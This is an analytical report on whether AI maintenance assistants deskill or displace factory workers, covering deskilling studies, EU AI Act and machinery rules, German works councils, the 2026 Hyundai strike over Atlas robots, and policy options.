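Some of the clearest evidence on whether using AI erodes experts' skills comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent in examinations they did without the AI. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. It also measured only how often doctors spotted growths, which is more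 like noticing that a pump is shaking than finding out why.

The practitioners in the *DiagnosticIQ* test may illustrate another part of Bainbridge's argument. Their job was to monitor equipment data, but those who knew a type of equipment were no better at diagnosing it than those who did not, as one would expect if monitoring does not teach diagnosis. The test cannot show whether they had lost the skill or never acquired it, and the doubts about the answer key apply here too.

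In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing and found that generative AI had no consistent effect on the skills required. Some companies used it so that less experienced people could do a job, while others needed as much expertise as before, or more, to check the results. Workers who used the tools were moving from doing a task to supervising it, as machinists did when CNC machines arrived. Armstrong and Shah observe that supervising machines can be a well-paid, interesting job, as in a nuclear power plant, or a poorly paid one that employers struggle to fill, as with many operators of automated factory equipment.

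The Alibaba experiment does not show whether the weaker agents learned anything they could use without the assistant, because the company gave it to everyone as soon as the four weeks were over. Similarly, the truck fleet technicians in the previous section made better decisions with the alerts, but the study did not test them afterwards with the alerts switched off.

There seems to be no direct study of how AI assistants affect maintenance apprentices. The robot studies give some reason for concern, since German regions with many robots had fewer openings for young people in manufacturing, and Danish firms adjusted to new machinery mainly by hiring less. But those results don't show what beginners learn once they have a job.

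### Replies to Bainbridge

A mechanic is better placed to learn than Bainbridge's control-room operator, because the mechanic still opens the machine. If the AI assistant identifies a bearing as the fault and the bearing is sound, the mechanic finds out immediately. Bainbridge thought people needed this kind of feedback to learn. It works best if the mechanic guesses the fault first, because someone who only follows an instruction has no prediction of their own to correct. The mechanic would lose this feedback if someone else dismantled the machine.

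Assistants can also teach. The Google report found that manual workers were using AI to learn on the job, and a newcomer on a night shift may have nobody else to ask. An assistant that explains why a reading points to the bearing and not the belt could teach an apprentice more than a busy senior colleague would, but one that only names the part to replace will teach very little. Armstrong and Shah therefore recommend designing both the software and the job so that workers keep learning.

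A more radical reply is that lost skill doesn't matter if the software is better, just as few people mind that engineers have forgotten how to use a slide rule. The *DiagnosticIQ* results partly support this, because the best model answered most of the questions that no panel member answered correctly. The faults that software fails to diagnose are therefore not always the ones that people find hardest.

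The test included 144 questions that no model solved, and the largest group of these concerned air conditioners for computer rooms. The hard cases often involved a chain of causes, such as a faulty sensor that made a compressor switch on and off, or a condition that mattered only after an earlier event. Newer models will probably solve many of them. As long as some remain unsolved, a plant needs a person who can reason through a fault from the beginning, and it may need that person at night when the network is down.

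Plants can also build practice into the job. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time each shift or train on simulators, though she warned that simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults. In the invented plant, suppose the crew has shrunk to 14 and each mechanic diagnoses 40 of the ordinary faults a year before looking at the assistant's answer. Including the difficult cases, each mechanic then makes about 54 diagnoses a year, slightly more than before the plant introduced the assistant. If each attempt takes an extra half-hour, the crew spends 280 more hours a year on diagnosis, which is less than a fifth of one mechanic's working time and costs about $11,000 at $40 an hour.

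Practice would cost much more if each attempt stopped a production line. A plant could avoid this by choosing machines that have a standby, or by having mechanics work from recorded readings after the repair. The harder problem is that a mechanic who can still diagnose faults unaided is valuable to any factory in the area, so a competitor may hire the mechanic after the plant has paid for the practice.

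## Can law, bargaining or design keep AI from displacing workers?

A factory that pays its mechanics to keep practising their skills has a cost that its competitors can avoid. A law or an industry-wide agreement could impose the same cost on all of them, and better tools might make skilled mechanics worth more to every employer. So far, European law requires companies to keep machines safe and to inform and consult workers, but it doesn't stop them from cutting jobs. Works councils and unions have protected some existing workers, but have done less for people whom factories would otherwise have hired.

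### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and puts most of its duties on systems that it classes as "high-risk". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act from 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. These are the rules that matter most to a factory:

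| Rule | Kind of duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, AI literacy | Training | Measures that help staff understand the AI they use | February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act, employment uses | Notice and oversight | Telling workers before use, and putting a competent person in charge | 2 December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety | Safe machines, including their software | 20 January 2027 |
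| AI requirements for machinery | Safety | Extra checks on AI that protects people from machines | 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Directive 2002/14/EC | Consultation | Talks about major changes to work | Already in force |
| Directive 98/59/EC | Consultation | Talks before mass dismissals | Already in force |

None of these rules sets a number of jobs that an employer must keep.

Most failure-prediction systems will fall outside the high-risk class. Under the 2026 amendments, AI that serves only to optimise performance does not count as a safety component of a machine unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety. A system that monitors a pump on a bottle-washing line would probably be exempt, but one that monitors a pump cooling a chemical reactor would not, because a missed fault could injure people.

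Software that manages the mechanics is more likely to be high-risk. The Act lists AI that helps decide on hiring, promotion or dismissal, monitors performance, or assigns tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits. This probably includes a program that ranks mechanics by their past speed, but probably not one that gives a repair to whoever holds the right certificate. Before using a listed system, an employer will have to inform the workers and their representatives but will not need their consent. The Act also bans AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover wearable fatigue sensors, because the Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion.

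The literacy duty applies to every employer that uses AI, however low the risk. It used to require companies to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of understanding, but now they must "take measures to support" it and need not guarantee any particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent website about the Act, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. A factory could probably comply with a short course on why the alerts are sometimes wrong, which is far less than training someone to diagnose a pump without them.

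The EU also moved most of the rules for AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, so that manufacturers would not have to follow two overlapping sets. The European Commission must write the new requirements by August 2028. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, the effect of these requirements will depend on what the Commission puts in them (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). The duties fall mainly on manufacturers. A factory takes them on if it modifies a machine so much that it creates a new hazard, for instance by letting AI control a press that used to run a fixed cycle.

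The consultation rules are older and do not mention AI. Each country chooses whether Directive 2002/14/EC covers companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20. Management must consult workers' representatives, with a view to reaching an agreement, on decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. Introducing an AI system that ends inspection rounds for the whole maintenance crew could well qualify. An older directive on health and safety, 89/391/EEC, requires employers of any size to consult workers on how new technology will affect their safety.

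Directive 98/59/EC also requires talks on how to avoid or reduce mass dismissals, but cuts to a maintenance crew can easily be too small to trigger it. Suppose a factory with 250 employees cuts its mechanics from 20 to 14. In a workplace of that size, the directive applies if the employer dismisses at least 25 people, a tenth of the workforce, within 30 days, or at least 20 within 90 days. Six dismissals would not reach either threshold unless the factory also cut enough other jobs. If six mechanics leave and the factory doesn't replace them, there are no dismissals to discuss.

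### German works councils

Germany gives workers' representatives more power than EU law requires. Employees in any workplace with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council, but are not required to. In 2015, 41 percent of German workers worked in a plant that had one. The proportion was 9 percent in plants with 5 to 50 employees and 89 percent in those with more than 500.

The employer must inform the works council about planned technology, including AI, and discuss the consequences for workers. If the council has to assess an AI system, it can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. The council has an equal say over technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation committee decides if the two sides can't agree. This includes a failure-prediction system that records who did each repair and how long it took. So although the council can't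 veto such a system to protect jobs, it can delay the system because it collects personal data, and use the delay to ask for training or job security.

The council has limited power over dismissals. The employer must hear the council before every dismissal, and the council can object on certain grounds. The employer may still give notice after an objection, but a worker who then sues can normally stay in the job until the case ends. When a company with more than 20 employees makes a major change to a plant, the council can demand a social plan, which usually includes severance pay. The conciliation committee can often impose one, but it can't forbid the change.

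Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, tested what these powers achieve when a plant automates. They linked a survey of German workplaces to employees' job and wage records and identified plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched people already working there with similar people in the same industry and occupation at plants with the same works council status, and tracked both groups. Works councils make jobs more secure even when a plant isn't automating, so matching on council status isolates their extra effect during automation. They then compared the results for plants with and without a works council.

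When a plant adopted robots, its blue-collar workers became about 4 percentage points more likely to stay, but only if the plant had a works council. Older workers gained most, and their employment rate rose by 2 percentage points in the following years. Among older workers and those in routine manual jobs, works councils raised wages by about 3.5 percent, mostly by preventing pay cuts. This fits the councils' powers, since they cannot negotiate wages directly but can influence the pay grade an employer assigns to a worker, including after a robot takes over the harder part of the job.

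A summary by the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2025), a German foundation with close ties to trade unions, reports that plants with and without works councils used and adopted robots equally often, but that plants with councils had a higher share of large, highly productive robots. In normal years, the share of staff in training was about 5 percentage points higher at plants with councils, and the gap widened to 14.5 points around the time plants adopted robots. Productivity then grew faster at the plants with councils.

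Findeisen and colleagues think that works councils make employers count some of the cost of displacing people. The earlier example of vibration checks illustrates this. Sensors at $115 a year saved the plant only $5 per pump. If the works council gets the plant to spend $20 per pump on retraining, those sensors no longer save money, though sensors that cost $75 still do. The plant therefore automates only where the gain is large, and the workers who lose a task get some help.

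The study has several limits. Employees decide whether to elect a works council, and plants that have one may differ in ways the matching did not capture, such as how far ahead managers plan. The study covers robots, and a plant that buys diagnostic software may behave differently. It also follows people who were already employed when the robots arrived, so it can't show what happened to those the plant would have hired later. In an article based on the same study, Findeisen and colleagues also report that works councils limited the earnings gains of non-production staff.

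The works councils made a difference only where the employer could replace workers easily. Where recruits were scarce, plants without a council kept their workers just as often as plants with one. A mechanic with rare skills may therefore need a works council less than a machine operator does, at least until an AI assistant makes those skills less rare.

### The dispute over humanoid robots at Hyundai

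South Korea has had the largest recent labour dispute to involve factory robots. Hyundai Motor owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas. Early in 2026 the group announced that it would use Atlas at its plant in Georgia, US, from 2028 and then at other plants in Korea and abroad. *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reports that the union responded by adding "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" to its demands in the annual wage talks. In June, more than 86 percent of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to allow a strike.

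Accounts differ on how much the strike was about robots. Lee describes automation as a new core issue that blocked the talks. But the union also wanted a bonus worth 30 percent of the previous year's net profit, and in July Hyundai said the demands concerned pay and conditions and were unrelated to Atlas, as the Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reported. Choi (2026), in the Korean-language *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결*, lists pay, bonuses, the reinstatement of dismissed workers and the retirement age as the points of conflict, but not robots. Robots were probably one grievance among several, and the union's bargaining strength came from all of them.

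The union stopped work for 60 hours in total and held its first full-day strike in ten years. Hyundai lost production of about 55,200 vehicles, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Estimates of lost sales range from about 1 trillion won to more than 2.3 trillion won, or roughly $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion.

Hyundai and its union reached a deal on 25 August. Besides higher pay and bonuses, Hyundai promised to share information about new projects and to work with the union on changes in the industry. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, reports that the company also agreed to create 500 new technical jobs on its domestic production lines to ease fears of job losses. In return, the union accepted that AI-driven machines and robots were essential to the company's competitiveness and survival.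 None of these reports mentions the employment guarantee the union had asked for. In the members' vote, 61.55 percent of voters, or 48.4 percent of all members, approved the deal.

After a costly strike, the union had a right to information and a modest number of hires. Its position was difficult from the start because the first robots will go to a plant in Georgia, which the Korean agreement doesn't cover. Less than a month after the deal, Hyundai was running a full-scale training centre for Atlas there. It plans to use about 25,000 of the robots at Hyundai and Kia plants worldwide over the next few years, according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026).

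### What unions and employers want

IndustriAll Europe, the federation of European industrial unions, supports Industry 5.0 but wants it to include stronger bargaining rights. It holds that whether new technology makes jobs better or worse depends on how companies introduce it. It therefore asks for transparency, a say for workers in decisions, and investment in training. Its main principle is "human-in-command", meaning that people stay in charge of any industrial process and its technology. The federation considers this crucial to preventing displacement and more intense work.

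The principle protects mechanics' authority better than their jobs. In the truck fleet described earlier, technicians decided on every repair, yet the researchers' simulation still implied about 9 percent fewer repairs. A factory could leave every decision to a mechanic and still need fewer mechanics. Bargaining over staffing levels or over bringing contractors' work in-house would address job losses directly.

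Employers argue that AI will help skilled workers rather than replace them, and that companies that hold back will lose business. Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, made the first argument at a media event (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Ford CEO sees blue-collar workers using AI as a ‘companion’*). He said AI would help Ford's more than 10,000 skilled-trades workers do more complex tasks and build expertise faster, and would ease an acute shortage of technical labour. He expects routine office jobs to suffer more.

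Ford's skilled workers are moving from conveyors and other mechanical equipment to robots, fibre cables and automated systems. New work of this kind can offset displacement, and it makes Farley's account plausible for mechanics who get the training. But Ford has an interest in calm labour relations, and American mechanics' recent pay does not reflect the shortage Farley cites. He also did not say how many skilled workers Ford expects to need.

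### Tools that extend a worker's expertise

Farley's "companion" resembles what Acemoglu and colleagues call pro-worker AI, which they define as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. The three economists believe such tools are technically feasible but companies will build too few of them. Developers and their customers see more profit in automating expertise, and the AI industry's highest goal is to build machines that outperform people at everything.

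A factory can profit more from a tool that lets a newcomer do a mechanic's repairs than from one that makes the mechanic more valuable, even if the mechanic's tool produces better repairs. A more valuable mechanic may get a raise or a better offer elsewhere, so the factory keeps only part of the benefit. A tool that lets a newcomer do the same repair lowers the wage the factory has to pay.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest nine policy directions. Some, such as investing in AI for health care and education, apply mainly outside factories, while others could affect which tools a plant chooses.

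One option is to change taxes that favour machines over people. American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages. If the $120 that a plant spends on checking a pump by hand includes this tax, the check would cost about $111.50 without it. Sensors at $115 would then no longer be worth buying, though sensors at $75 still would. Tax reform can therefore prevent automation that saves very little.

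Another option is to protect workers from what the paper calls "expertise theft", including through intellectual property rights. If mechanics had rights in the repair notes that train diagnostic systems, they could ask for payment or for limits on how the notes are used. One mechanic's notes would be worth little alone, so these rights would be most useful if a union or works council exercised them for the whole crew.

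Acemoglu and colleagues also want workers to have more say, as they do through German works councils, and they want governments to loosen occupational licensing. Looser licensing could hurt the aircraft mechanics in their own example, whose certification protects them from untrained competitors.

The economist Joshua Gans, who shares Acemoglu and colleagues' wish for more equal incomes, objects that their paper does not clearly define pro-worker AI. The definition is hard to apply to AI maintenance assistants because the same assistant can make an apprentice more capable and an experienced mechanic's knowledge less scarce. A regulator or grant-making agency would have to decide whose expertise counts. Acemoglu and colleagues recognise the problem, since they put tools that level expertise in a separate category.

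A more practical objection is that a company can choose a helpful tool and still need fewer people. In the earlier plant with 200 machines, the assistant alone reduced the crew from 20 mechanics to 18, although the mechanics kept all their tasks. The assistant and the prediction system together freed 8,400 hours a year, so keeping the whole crew busy would take 42 hours of new work per machine per year. Checking sensors and correcting the model's records would hardly take that long, so the plant would also have to give the mechanics bigger projects, such as rebuilding old machines or installing new ones. It could take over this work from contractors, but then the contractors' mechanics would lose it.

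Companies' current aims also work against the proposal. Companies often adopt AI to do existing tasks faster, more cheaply or with fewer people, according to an MIT Sloan article. Such an employer can buy an assistant designed for experts and then use the time it saves to shrink the crew.

### Can a factory refuse to automate?

Refusing AI can also put jobs at risk, because customers may go to a cheaper competitor. In the Netherlands, robots cut hours worked at rival firms by much more than they added at the firms that installed them. But whether refusal would eliminate more mechanics' jobs than adoption depends on how much the technology saves.

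If the same plant's competitors adopt the prediction system and the assistant while it does not, their saving on maintenance labour lets them charge 1.4 percent less. If each 1 percent difference in price reduces the plant's sales by 4 percent, the value Humlum assumed for Danish firms, its sales fall by about 5.6 percent and it needs about 19 mechanics instead of 20. It would need 14.4 if it adopted the systems and matched its competitors' prices, so the mechanics would be better off if it refused.

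If a plant with 400 operators loses 5.6 percent of its sales because it doesn't adopt the systems, about 22 of the operators' jobs are at risk, while adopting them puts none of those jobs at risk. A works council represents both operators and maintenance workers, and the operators have more votes.

The balance changes if AI also cuts downtime, spare parts and scrap. Under these assumptions, mechanics lose as many jobs if their plant refuses AI as if it adopts it, once competitors save about 7 percent of total costs. A saving that large is possible where maintenance makes up a large part of costs. A plant could also lose a whole contract at once, or its owner could close it, and then the mechanics would all lose their jobs. The argument from competition is therefore strong for a workforce as a whole and for plants with high maintenance costs, but weaker for mechanics in plants where maintenance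 is cheap.

If an agreement required every plant in an industry to retrain its mechanics, none could undercut the others by dismissing them. But imports would still come from countries without the rule, and a multinational could put new technology into a plant outside the agreement, as Hyundai is doing in Georgia.

### Layoffs, hiring and total employment

"Without displacing workers" can mean that a factory lays nobody off, that it keeps hiring as many people as before, or that employment in the whole economy does not fall. A measure that achieves one of these may fail at the others.

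| Measure | Prevents layoffs | Prevents a fall in hiring | Prevents a fall in total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Machinery Regulation | No | No | No |
| Duty to consult workers | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| German works council rights | Often, for existing staff | No evidence | No evidence |
| Job guarantee in a collective agreement | Yes, until it expires | No, and it may reduce hiring | No |
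| Agreed number of new hires | Indirectly | Yes, for that number | Only slightly |
| Assistant for trained mechanics | Only if work grows | Only if work grows | Only if work grows |
| AI that creates new tasks | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Lower taxes on labour | Where automation barely pays | Where automation barely pays | Perhaps a little |

A job guarantee can reduce hiring because an employer that cannot lay workers off can shrink only by not replacing those who leave. Volkswagen and the union IG Metall agreed on such a guarantee in December 2024, in a dispute about costs rather than AI. Volkswagen gave up compulsory layoffs in Germany until the end of 2030, and the union accepted more than 35,000 job cuts by then through measures such as early retirement. The company also planned to reduce its yearly intake of apprentices from 1,400 to 600.

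Hyundai's promise to hire 500 workers addresses recruitment directly, but the number is small. The union has 39,638 members. If their ages were spread evenly over a 35-year career, about 1,100 would retire each year, or some 1,700 in the year and a half that the hiring covers. At that rate, Hyundai's workforce would shrink even without layoffs unless it also hired others. The deal would also raise the retirement age from 60 to 65 if the government changes the law. Keeping older workers longer would slow the decline but leave fewer openings for young workers in the meantime.

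The German regional study of robots found the same division between people with jobs and people looking for one. In slides for *Adjusting to Robots*, an earlier version of that study, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018) put the loss at two manufacturing jobs per robot and link the retraining of existing workers to the legal cost of dismissing them. Laws and works councils can therefore help the people a factory already employs. But a school-leaver who doesn't become a mechanic depends for other work on employers outside the factory, which its agreements don't cover.
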